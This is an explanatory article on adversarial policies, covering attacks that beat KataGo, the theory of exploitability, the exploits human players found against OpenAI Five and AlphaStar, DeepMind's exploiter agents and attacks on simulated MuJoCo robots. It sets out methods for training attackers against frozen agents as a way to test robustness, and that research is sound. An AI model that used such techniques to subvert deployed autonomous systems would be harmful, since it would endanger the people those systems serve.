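# Adversarial policies: how weak players beat strong AI agents, and what that means for testing autonomous systems

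## What it means to beat an agent without playing well

KataGo is a publicly available program that plays the board game Go far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. A team member who was a novice at Go then beat the new program.

Researchers call a program of this kind an adversarial policy, an opponent trained to defeat one agent by provoking its mistakes rather than by playing well. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) had earlier trained such opponents against simulated robots, and human players had found comparable weaknesses in video-game agents. This matters outside games because researchers apply the same training methods to autonomous driving, automated trading and air combat. A good record against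 ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how a system in those fields would fare against a hostile one.

### The frozen victim

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the rule that determines how likely it is to take each action, given what it observes. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward (in a game, typically positive for a win and negative for a loss), and the actions that led to higher reward become more likely. KataGo learned Go through self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

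An attack starts where that training ends. The victim is a finished agent with frozen weights, so it does not learn during the attack, however often it loses. Gleave and colleagues show what follows from this. They describe the contest as a two-player Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state once both players have acted, and a reward function R for each player. Such a game is normally hard to learn because each player's best action depends on what the other does, and the other keeps changing. A frozen victim does not change. Its action in any state is a random draw with fixed probabilities, like a throw of loaded dice, and one can fold the draw into the rules of the game. With α for the attacker and ν for the victim:

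T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν)

R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′)

where a_ν comes from the victim's policy π_ν(· | s), s is the current state, s′ the next one, and a_α the attacker's action. The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side of either line. What remains is a one-player problem, a Markov decision process, in which the attacker looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (a discount factor makes later rewards count for less). Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. The reduction is exact only if the state includes everything that the victim's choice depends on, such as the contents of its memory. And the attacker still has to learn by playing, even when it knows the rules of the game perfectly, because the unknown policy π_ν now sits inside T_α.

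Freezing the victim is a realistic assumption, and it gives the attacker a large advantage. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Gleave said that if someone could give him amnesia after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a move to which he reliably gave a stupid reply. A victim that adapted to its losses would be harder to exploit, but reinforcement learning needs so much experience that the victim would lose a great many games first.

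### Exploitability and its lower bound

In game theory, the attacker's ideal policy is called a best response, the policy that scores highest against a given opponent's policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give the same expected score, called the value of the game. A player using an equilibrium policy averages at least that value against any opponent.

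Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, take the value of the game, subtract what the policy earns against a best response, and average the result over the two players. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write the same quantity as

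expl(π) = ½ [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)]

where J is player 1's expected score, the maximum runs over every possible policy π₁′ for player 1, and the minimum over every possible π₂′ for player 2. This is the average score of an ideal opponent that takes each side in half of the games. If it is zero, no opponent can do better than break even.

Measuring exploitability exactly means finding the best response among all possible policies, which requires a pass through the whole tree of possible games. That is barely feasible for the two-player form of limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and impossible in practice for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. A trained attacker is only the best opponent that one training run found. No policy can score more than the best response, so the attacker's score is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, and the true value may be much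 higher. A successful attack therefore proves a weakness. If an attack fails, the victim may be sound, or the attacker may have had too little training, too small a network or an unsuitable algorithm.

Timbers and colleagues also tested their learned attacker on very simple poker agents whose exploitability can be calculated, which gives an idea of how loose the bound can be. In a simplified two-player hold'em, the attacker recovered only 69% of the true figure against an agent that always calls, but 99% against random play. An older method with hand-written poker knowledge recovered 99% against the agent that always calls and 65% against random play, so the estimate depends on the attacker as well as the victim.

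Even exact exploitability is a coarse measure. A strong chess program with one fatal line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best response wins every game against either. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs, and Wang and colleagues report the computation used alongside the win rate. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested how exploitable Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, was by training new opponents against frozen copies from different stages of its training. Against the more advanced copies, the opponents' average reward dropped to about 0.25 units a round. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the test used only one type of attacker, and a better one could raise the figure.

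### Why self-play should produce a safe agent

Most victims in this field are trained through self-play, and there is a reasonable argument that this should make them resistant to attack. In an idealised version of self-play, each player switches at every step to an exact best response to the other's last policy. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if the policies ever stop changing, each is a best response to the other. The pair is then a Nash equilibrium, which has zero exploitability.

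However, the sequence may never stop. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock again, so self-play cycles forever and each policy loses every round to the next. Fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, avoids this by computing each new best response against the average of all earlier policies. The exploitability of that average shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. Plain self-play can also cycle in poker and other games with hidden information, but it has a convergence proof for zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, where both players see the whole position, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

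Real training departs from the ideal in ways that matter even for Go. Time and compute are limited, so each best-response computation stops before it reaches an exact answer. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that methods which keep a pool of past opponents then fill it with under-trained policies. Plain self-play also assumes that a version which beats its predecessor beats all the earlier versions too, as *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) makes explicit. When this assumption fails, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another.

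The third difficulty is coverage, and it seems the most important for Go. Gleave told Filan that self-play probably explores only a small part of the space of possible policies. Two competent copies of one agent rarely reach the positions that a bad or peculiar opponent would create, so the network gets little practice in them. Wang and colleagues add that KataGo was bound to have weak spots because no computer can play Go perfectly, but they expected self-play to have already removed the easy ones.

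Training methods without a convergence guarantee can produce agents as good as those from methods with one. Rudolph and colleagues ran 7,000 training runs on five hidden-information games that were just small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Algorithms derived from fictitious play and other procedures with convergence proofs did no better than well-tuned self-play with generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's weights directly towards higher reward. The team suspects that earlier comparisons used poor settings for the generic methods, in particular too little encouragement of random play. The theoretical case against self-play is therefore weaker than it looks. However, these games have only a few million distinguishable situations, far fewer than Go, so low exploitability in them is weak evidence about how well self-play covers a game too large for any training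 run to explore fully.

### Telling an exploit from better play

A program that beats a strong agent may simply be stronger. Anyone could "attack" KataGo by training a copy of it for longer, or by letting the copy search more positions before each move, but this would reveal nothing about KataGo's faults. Rock-paper-scissors shows how to distinguish a stronger player from one that exploits its opponent's faults. In this example, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the victim plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

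| Opponent | Average score per round against the victim |
|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.50 × (+1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = +0.25 |
| Always rock | 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) = 0 |
| Always scissors | 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25 |

Always-paper is the best response to the victim, and because the value of the game is 0, the victim's exploitability is 0.25. Yet always-paper is a bad player, since always-scissors beats it in every round. Always-scissors in turn loses an average of 0.25 a round to the victim. These results form a cycle, so no ranking by strength can put the three players in order, and the success of always-paper must come from something particular to the victim, which is its excess of rock. A perfect player would choose each option a third of the time and break even on average against every opponent, including this victim.

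Wang and colleagues test for non-transitivity in Go. The attacker must beat the victim, the victim must beat a baseline player, and the baseline player must beat the attacker. Their victim is KataGo and their baseline is a human novice. A program that was simply stronger than KataGo would also beat the novice, so it would fail the test.

The test gives a yes or no answer, but wins can be more or less non-strategic, meaning that they depend on the victim's error and would fail against an ordinary competent opponent. Competent players form cycles too. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) mentions openings in chess and Go that do well against certain other openings without any general advantage, so players of equal skill can have lopsided records against each other. These records reflect style rather than a malfunction. Filan described a less strategic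 case from his own games of Go, in which moves that resemble a standard opening but need a different reply catch a player who has only learned the pattern. A reasonable gauge is how weak a baseline player can be and still beat the attacker. An attacker that only a professional can beat can play the game well, while one that loses to a novice has little skill besides the exploit.

### Whether skill removes the cycles

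Before the attacks on KataGo, there was reason to think strong Go programs would be free of such cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how much cycling occurs among players of that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, among the weakest players, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play. If this is right, games become more transitive as players approach perfect play, and the best players should differ mainly in how good they are.

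There is a proof that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the construction, each player uses the stones on one half of the board to transmit a code number, and the two then win or lose on purpose according to a table fixed in advance. These are weak strategies that no human would use. The narrowing towards the top, which is the part relevant to KataGo, rests on experiments. For most of the games, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled around 1,000 agents, chiefly search programs of varying depth, and played them against each other. They used a 3 × 3 board for Go. Later evidence is mixed. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with most cycling at middling ratings. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found a different pattern in the AlphaStar League, a population of StarCraft II agents, where the number of cyclic relations correlated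 strongly with strength.

Wang and colleagues present their novice-level attacker as evidence against the claim as it applies to Go. The attacker contradicts the strict form, in which every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one. A looser form, which Czarnecki and colleagues also give, compares only whole groups of strategies and allows individual upsets. The sampling is a bigger problem, because the search programs of different depths were all built to play well or, in a few cases, to lose, and none was trained against a particular network. Balduzzi and colleagues had already warned that an agent that looks inferior in a sample may belong to a cycle the sample does not reveal. Czarnecki and colleagues conceded that reinforcement learning can return very weak strategies that beat a given opponent and do nothing else. Ratings may well predict results among strong players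 who developed independently, yet be useless for predicting how one of them will do against an opponent trained to beat it.

### Moves, sensors and access

Earlier attacks on trained agents altered their input. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), for example, changed the images that reached agents in four Atari video games. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attacks of this type assume that the attacker can reach the victim's observation channels or infer what passes through them. An adversarial policy works without that access, using only the moves open to any player. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian, who can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Gleave remarked in the interview that somebody who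 controlled a robot's sensors would have much easier ways of breaking it.

An attack through ordinary moves stays within the game, so exploitability measures it and an equilibrium policy would withstand it. Altering an agent's observations changes the game itself. The survey cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that, under worst-case alterations, there may be no policy that is optimal in every state.

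Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim. With black-box access, which Gleave and colleagues assumed, the attacker sees only the victim's actions. With gray-box access, it can also run the victim's network on any input but can't read the weights. Wang and colleagues chose this level because it is open to anyone who can run a copy of the program. With white-box access, the attacker can also read the weights and the internal activations, the intermediate values the network computes in reaching a decision. More access can greatly reduce the training an attacker needs. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) tested attackers that received the victim's activations or the victim's estimate of how well it was doing, and the best of them did as well after 5 million training steps as a black-box attacker did after 50 million.

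Such attackers would be useful in trials of military systems, where a red force plays the enemy. A scripted red force presents only the threats its writers thought of, whereas one that learns is rewarded for anything that makes the system fail, including things nobody thought of. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo widely since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited its weaknesses before a trained opponent did.

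## 2017–2019: human players beat Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents

Human players found weaknesses of this kind in Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents without using a trained attacker. Between 2017 and 2019, the research organisation OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built agents that beat leading professionals at these video games, then let many more people play against them. Some of those people won, using methods that ranged from odd tricks to ordinary good play. DeepMind also trained its own attackers and used them to strengthen its agents.

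### Two games played in real time

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Three paths called lanes, guarded by towers, connect the bases. Small computer-controlled fighters called creeps continually march down the lanes and attack any enemy they meet. Players earn gold from creeps and spend it on items that strengthen their heroes. Each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings. A full game lasts about 45 minutes. Some tournaments also include a one-against-one version, in which a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

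StarCraft II is usually played by two players. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), sends workers to gather resources, and uses them to produce buildings and an army. A player must run this economy while directing individual units in battle, and send out scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. The game has no single best strategy, as DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) points out, so cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are part of normal play even among experts.

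### The one-against-one bot

OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent played only one-against-one games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how self-play took it in about a month from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating the best professionals. The agent acted about as often as a human does, through a programming interface designed to give it the information a human player can see. OpenAI also wrote a few dozen item builds, which are plans for which items a hero buys, for the agent to train with.

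In August 2017, during the week of The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship, the agent beat Arteezy 10–0, the top one-on-one player Sumail 6–0, and the former world champion Dendi 2–0. Sumail called it unbeatable, although he went 2–1 against the previous day's version.

Another professional, Pajkatt, had won one game out of three on the Monday. He bought a magic wand early, lured the agent into a fight and used the wand to restore his health during it. The agent was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI fixed this weakness only after Pajkatt had exposed it, by adding his purchases to the list of builds and continuing the self-play. By Thursday the agent had learned to counter the wand by attacking from outside its opponent's field of view, which denies the wand the charges it needs. OpenAI's team had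 not known about that rule.

Self-play also produced tricks that copies of the agent used on each other. On the Wednesday, OpenAI's newest version kept losing a lot of health at the start of the game, and the team considered going back to an older one. The agent was baiting its opponents, because it had learned that other copies would attack too aggressively if it looked weak. Further self-play removed the habit as the copies learned to counter it. In the meantime, OpenAI used Monday's version for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game.

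OpenAI also let visitors at an event at The International try to beat the agent by any means. The visitors played over 1,000 games, compared with about 30 in total for the professionals whose results OpenAI listed. OpenAI sorted the visitors' successful exploits into three types.

In creep pulling, the visitor approached the agent's creeps as they appeared behind two of its towers, so that the creeps chased the visitor instead of marching down the lane. The visitor repeated this with each new group until dozens of creeps were following the visitor around the map. The agent's tower gradually wore down and fell.

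In the speed-item opening, the visitor bought an orb of venom and a wind lace early. These items made the visitor's hero much faster than the agent's at level 1, which was enough to catch the agent and kill it once. The visitor then had to use that lead to get a second kill.

The level-1 raze strategy depended on aim. A raze is a burst of damage that the hero in these games can cast at a spot on the ground. Several visitors killed the agent at level 1 by landing three to five razes in a short time. These visitors had matchmaking ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, while 58% of players are rated below 3,000.

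These methods differ in how much they depend on a fault in the agent. Creep pulling is the clearest exploit, since a competent human would notice the missing creeps and stop the visitor from collecting more. The razes are close to ordinary strong play and would kill a human player's hero too. The speed-item opening falls in between, because extra speed helps against anyone, but a careful opponent could stay near a tower until the advantage faded. OpenAI did not say how many games the visitors won, so the methods' reliability cannot be compared. Some ideas failed, including an attempt to distract the agent with a courier, the unit that carries items to a hero.

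OpenAI expected to fix these faults as it had fixed the one behind the loss to Pajkatt, by adding the missing situation to training and letting the agent learn to handle it through self-play. It did not think this would be enough for the five-player game, where, it wrote, "such issues aren't exploits at all". With ten heroes on the map and hundreds of items to choose from, strange situations come up all the time, and no team could list them all in advance. OpenAI wanted an agent that could cope with situations it had never seen.

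OpenAI's main tool for this was randomisation. The early one-against-one agent beat other bots but did badly against humans until the team began to vary the heroes' health, speed and starting level at random during training (OpenAI, 2018). When a test player later found a way to beat the agent consistently, OpenAI increased the randomisation and the test player started to lose. Randomisation is a more general repair than adding one item build, because nobody has to know exactly what the agent is missing. But it covers only the quantities that somebody thought to vary, and the visitors' exploits worked against an agent trained this way.

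### OpenAI Five and the world champions

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for the full game, controlled each of its five heroes with a separate copy of the same neural network, which had about 159 million weights (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The newest version played against itself in 80% of training games and against older versions in the other 20%. The older opponents were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent that only has to beat its latest predecessor forgets how to play against others.

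Each older version i had a score qᵢ, and the training system chose it as an opponent with probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. If the newest version won, qᵢ fell by 0.01/(Npᵢ), where N is the number of older versions. If the older version won, its score stayed the same. The newest version therefore played more often against older versions that could still beat it. But every opponent was a version of the agent itself, so the agent could not train against a strategy that no version had tried.

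OpenAI again tried to widen the range of situations by randomising the heroes, their items and their starting strength. The five heroes tended to move together along a single lane and fight whoever approached. This brought quick gains but gave up the resources in the other lanes. To discourage this, OpenAI assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and penalised it for leaving them, though a later test showed little benefit.

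The agent played a restricted version of Dota 2 in which it could use 17 of the 117 heroes, and neither side could buy items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts controlled the courier, the order in which heroes bought items and which items they kept in reserve, so training could not change these behaviors.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five played three games against a team of very strong players, four of whom had been professionals. It won the first two but lost the third after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it, OpenAI (2018) reports. The choice of heroes can matter a great deal in Dota 2, so the audience could weaken the agent before the game began, but the human team still had to win.

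At The International later that month, the agent lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, after about 51 minutes, and to a team of Chinese star players after 45. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Six days earlier, OpenAI had started training it under a new rule that gave the whole team a single courier, which the enemy could kill. Under the old rule, each hero had an invulnerable courier that kept bringing healing items, so the heroes could attack almost without a break. OpenAI attributed the defeats to too little training, remaining bugs and the agent's scripted parts, rather than to the rule change.

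Berner and colleagues describe a weakness that may be more relevant. Early in training, the agent sought large group fights instead of building up resources. It won quickly if these fights went well, but if the other team avoided fighting early on, it fell far behind and could not recover. Such losses often took more than 45 minutes, and both defeats at The International were about that long or longer. But those two defeats are only weak evidence of an exploit, since teams this strong could have won with strategies that also work against humans.

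Over the next eight months OpenAI mainly trained the agent for longer, with eight times as much computation in total. By April 2019 it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. According to OpenAI (2019), it won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version, although those games used a newer release of Dota 2, which favoured the newer agent. On 13 April the agent beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

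OG's player N0tail doubted that the result would hold up over more games. He said his team would certainly win one out of five, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. He thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, meaning which parts of the map each side can see. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher who quoted the interview, expected somebody to find an easy way to win once OpenAI opened the agent to the public, and argued that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

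### The Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could register to play against OpenAI Five in an online event called the Arena. OpenAI held it to find out how exploitable the agent was, because beating one champion team in a show match could not show this. Players knew they were facing the agent, and they told each other about its weaknesses on Reddit and in chat groups.

Berner and colleagues count 3,193 teams and 7,257 games, of which the agent won 7,215 (99.4%) and lost 42. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games the agent won, some of them straight after an unfavourable choice of heroes. Humans won about 1% of the 4,117 games that both sides played out. That percentage probably overstates the humans' chances a little, because most of the teams that left were losing, though a few left for technical or personal reasons.

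| | Games |
|---|---|
| Agent won, game played out | 4,075 |
| Agent won, humans abandoned the game | 3,140 |
| Humans won | 42 |
| Total | 7,257 |

Twenty-nine teams won at least once. The first win came after 459 games, just over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. It went to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and that three others won three in a row. These figures can't all be right, because those four teams would have at least 19 wins between them, leaving at most 23 for the other 25 winning teams.

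If the totals from Berner and colleagues and the ten-win team are correct, at least 24 of the 29 teams won exactly once. The concentration of human wins was therefore mostly due to one team, which had nearly a quarter of them. Even the teams with a win usually lost, with a win rate of 24% according to GamesBeat. Ten wins suggest that a team had a method for beating the agent, whereas a single win may just mean that a good team had a good game.

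According to ONE Esports, the ten-win team relied on split-pushing, in which players spread out over the lanes, attack buildings where the enemy is absent and avoid large fights. The team also killed the agent's creeps before they could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to destroy when the attacker has no creeps nearby, so the agent's heroes could not break into the base by themselves. The human players used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and run. The agent also failed to return to defend its Ancient. Once the Ancient was exposed, heroes with items chosen for damaging buildings could destroy it quickly.

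Split-pushing is a sound strategy for a team that would lose a straight fight, and human teams use it against each other. It was also a natural choice against an agent that relied on group fights and had earlier done badly against opponents who avoided them. By playing against copies of itself, such an agent probably got plenty of practice in group fights and much less in chasing five scattered heroes.

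The rest of the method depended on mistakes that a competent team would not keep making. Experienced players come back when their Ancient is in danger, and they can reveal invisible enemies. OpenAI's early internal matches had not allowed invisibility, which may help explain why the agent dealt with it badly. The ten-win method is best described as a good plan that became an exploit in its later stages. Against humans, it would still have been reasonable, but less reliable.

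Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility with more training, but he called its scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", according to ONE Esports. An attacker who finds a fault in the scripted parts can keep exploiting it no matter how much more self-play the agent does.

Brockman also said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. The results support this. GamesBeat counts 115 players who beat the agent in competitive games. Their average rating was 6,500, and most held the game's highest rank. If players had found a trick like creep pulling during the Arena, weaker teams would probably have copied it, and the agent would have lost many more games by the last day.

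The Arena was a brief search for exploits, however. Each team played 2.3 games on average, far fewer than the 50 that N0tail had asked for. The event's games totaled 10.7 years of playing time, including about 35,000 cooperative games in which the agent's heroes played alongside humans. A trained attacker can play one victim hundreds of thousands of times. The Arena showed that OpenAI Five was hard for people to exploit over a long weekend, but it did not test what such an attacker would have found.

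After the Arena, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of their code. Rerun used about a fifth as much training computation as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of its games against it. Rerun learned through self-play, not by training against OpenAI Five, so it probably won by playing better in general. Still, the results show that an agent can win 99.4% of its games against the public and lose almost every game to another agent.

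### AlphaStar loses to MaNa

A few months earlier, in December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar agents had beaten two StarCraft II professionals from Team Liquid, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. TLO normally played Zerg, but both matches were Protoss against Protoss. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

AlphaStar was a population of agents. DeepMind first trained a network to imitate human games, then created a league in which many agents improved by playing one another. New agents branched off from existing ones, and DeepMind kept frozen copies of the old ones as opponents. For each game against the professionals, DeepMind drew a different agent from the mixture of league members that was hardest to exploit. The players therefore never met the same agent twice, and a weakness that MaNa noticed in one game might not exist in the next. Mixing strategies makes sense when strategies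 beat one another in cycles, but it meant that these ten games could not test how well one agent would hold up against an opponent who was learning how it played.

MaNa said after his defeat that he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. In January 2019, he played one more game, this time live, against a new agent. The earlier agents had received data on all visible units on the map at once, but the new one had to move a camera, as humans do, and could act only on what was in view. According to PCGamesN, it had an early lead but made mistakes in the middle of the game.

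MaNa kept raiding the agent's base with a small force. Each time, the agent brought its army home, MaNa withdrew, and he returned once the army had set off again. This gave him time to build a stronger army. He then won the game with Immortals, heavily armoured units that do well against the Stalkers the agent relied on.

Raiding is standard strategy in StarCraft II and works against humans too. The agent's mistake was to keep responding in the same way, which hurt its own position, whereas a good human player would leave enough units at home to stop the raids and send the rest to attack. MaNa's win was therefore partly an exploit, although it took a professional to carry it out.

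The agent was a prototype with only seven days of league training, while its predecessors came from a league that had run for 14 days. Its use of a camera was also new. One game is not enough to tell whether it lost because of the short training, the camera or something common to all the agents. DeepMind's internal rankings gave little warning of the loss. They placed the camera version above 7,000 points, almost level with the version that saw the whole map and above DeepMind's estimates for both professionals. But those ratings came from games within the league, where perhaps no opponent raided as persistently as MaNa did.

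### Agents trained to find weaknesses

Later in 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) described a new AlphaStar that played all three races and used the camera. Its league had 12 agents in training at any time. Only the three main agents, one for each race, were meant to play well against everyone.

The other nine were exploiters. Three main exploiters trained solely to beat the current main agents. Six league exploiters played against all past members of the league and looked for weaknesses that many of them shared. The training system regularly reset exploiters to the network that imitated humans, so that they would search for new strategies instead of refining old ones. Each agent used 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days, so three-quarters of this hardware went to finding faults.

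A main exploiter is close to an adversarial policy. Vinyals and colleagues note that exploiters may quickly discover specialist strategies that are themselves easy to exploit. But a main exploiter's victim, the main agent, keeps learning. When an exploiter finds a weakness, the main agent starts losing those games, which puts pressure on it to learn a reply. Past exploiters also stay in the league as frozen opponents, so a main agent that forgets the reply will meet the problem again.

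The main agents chose their past opponents through prioritised fictitious self-play. Instead of weighting all past versions equally, as fictitious play does, this method picks each in proportion to how often it beats the agent. If w(B) is the share of games that opponent B wins against the agent, then

P(B) = w(B) / Σ w(C)

where the sum runs over all available opponents C. Suppose that there are three opponents, which beat the agent in 50%, 25% and 5% of games. The agent will then play them in 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25% of these training games. An opponent that never wins drops out, and one that becomes dangerous again comes back. The main agents mixed such games with ordinary self-play, which helped them to learn faster.

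Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment that used one map, Protoss-against-Protoss games, and a league of only main agents. They measured playing strength with Elo ratings based on results against a set of test agents. To see how much the agent forgot, they recorded its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
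|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced an agent with nearly the highest rating, but its lowest win rate against any past version averaged below 50%. The ratings alone would not have revealed this weakness. The mixed method produced a slightly stronger agent that was much less prone to forgetting how to beat past versions.

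The next comparison added the exploiters. Its second measure is relative population performance, which Vinyals and colleagues use to show how exploitable a whole league is. A higher figure means the league is less exploitable.

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

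The exploiters helped on both measures. The total gain of 284 points on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent would win about 84% of games against the weaker one. During the full training run, the main exploiters also became less successful against the main agents, and the main agents improved against separate test agents that followed particular human strategies. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust, which seems fair.

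The rise from 6% to 62% should be interpreted more cautiously because it applies to the whole league. Exploiters give the league more strategies to respond with, so it could become harder to exploit even if each main agent kept some weaknesses. A person who plays AlphaStar online faces only one main agent. The most important test of that agent would be to freeze it and train a new attacker against it for as long as possible. The exploiters came close to this, but their opponents kept changing and regular resets limited how far each search could go.

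The exploiters' training may also have limited what they found. Every agent in the league started from a network that imitated humans, and was penalised when its action probabilities differed from that network's. This helped because StarCraft II has so many possible actions that random trial and error rarely finds a working strategy. In the ablation tests, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of only 149. But imitating humans would also tend to keep the exploiters close to human play. They were well suited to finding a better version of MaNa's raids, but probably less suited to finding a strategy that no human would consider.

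### The public ladder

DeepMind tested the new agents on Battle.net, the official online service for StarCraft II, which matches players of similar strength. Versions from the middle of training played 60 games for each race, and the final agents then played 30 for each. The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above those of 99.8% of ranked human players.

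Human players still won some games. Vinyals and colleagues report a perfect record for only one pairing, AlphaStar's Protoss agent against Terran opponents. The ratings do not show why AlphaStar lost games in other pairings. Some opponents may have provoked a repeated mistake, as MaNa did, and others may have played better, since the service paired the agents with some of the best players in the world.

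The ladder was also a much weaker test of exploitability than the Arena. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents did not know they were facing an agent. They had no reason to try strange strategies, and they could not ask for another game or share what they learned with other players. DeepMind chose these conditions to estimate the agents' strength fairly, and Vinyals and colleagues state that the conditions do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation under repeated play.

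Only the exploiters had both repeated attempts and an incentive to look for faults. Their declining success suggests that AlphaStar had learned to counter attackers with their design and training budget, though not necessarily any attacker. This still went further than plain self-play. No one has yet tried to defend Go programs by training them against a comparable population of opponents.

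## 2019–2022: attackers trained against simulated robots

In May 2019, a month after OpenAI's Arena, Gleave and colleagues published attacks on simulated robots that could run, kick and wrestle. Several of the robots lost most of their games to opponents that lay on the ground or knelt. Over the next three years, other researchers built stronger attackers against the same robots and tried the method on Pong, StarCraft II and simulated football.

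### The contests and the attackers

Trapit Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI created the contests and the victim agents in 2018. The contests run in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of jointed bodies.

In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout in which the goalkeeper has to stay near the goal and wins if the kicker fails to score. In Sumo Humans, two players start at random positions in a round arena, and a player wins by staying on its feet until the other falls. The players in these three games have humanoid bodies. Sumo Ants is the same as Sumo Humans except that the players have four legs. The victims were one runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ants.

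Each player observes the positions and velocities of its own joints and the contact forces on them. It also observes the positions of its opponent's joints, so an attacker can change what the victim observes just by changing its own posture.

Bansal and colleagues trained the victims in pairs through self-play, with each player facing randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Training took between 680 and 1,360 million time steps, each a single round of observing and acting. Gleave told Filan that the OpenAI team had also pushed one of the victims with random forces, and that the victims coped well.

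Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of its victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

The attackers had black-box access, and their only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. They earned nothing for standing up, guarding the goal or otherwise playing well. Gleave told Filan that he had not expected this to work, because an untrained attacker had to beat a capable victim without practising on easier opponents first. His colleague Michael Dennis kept trying until it worked.

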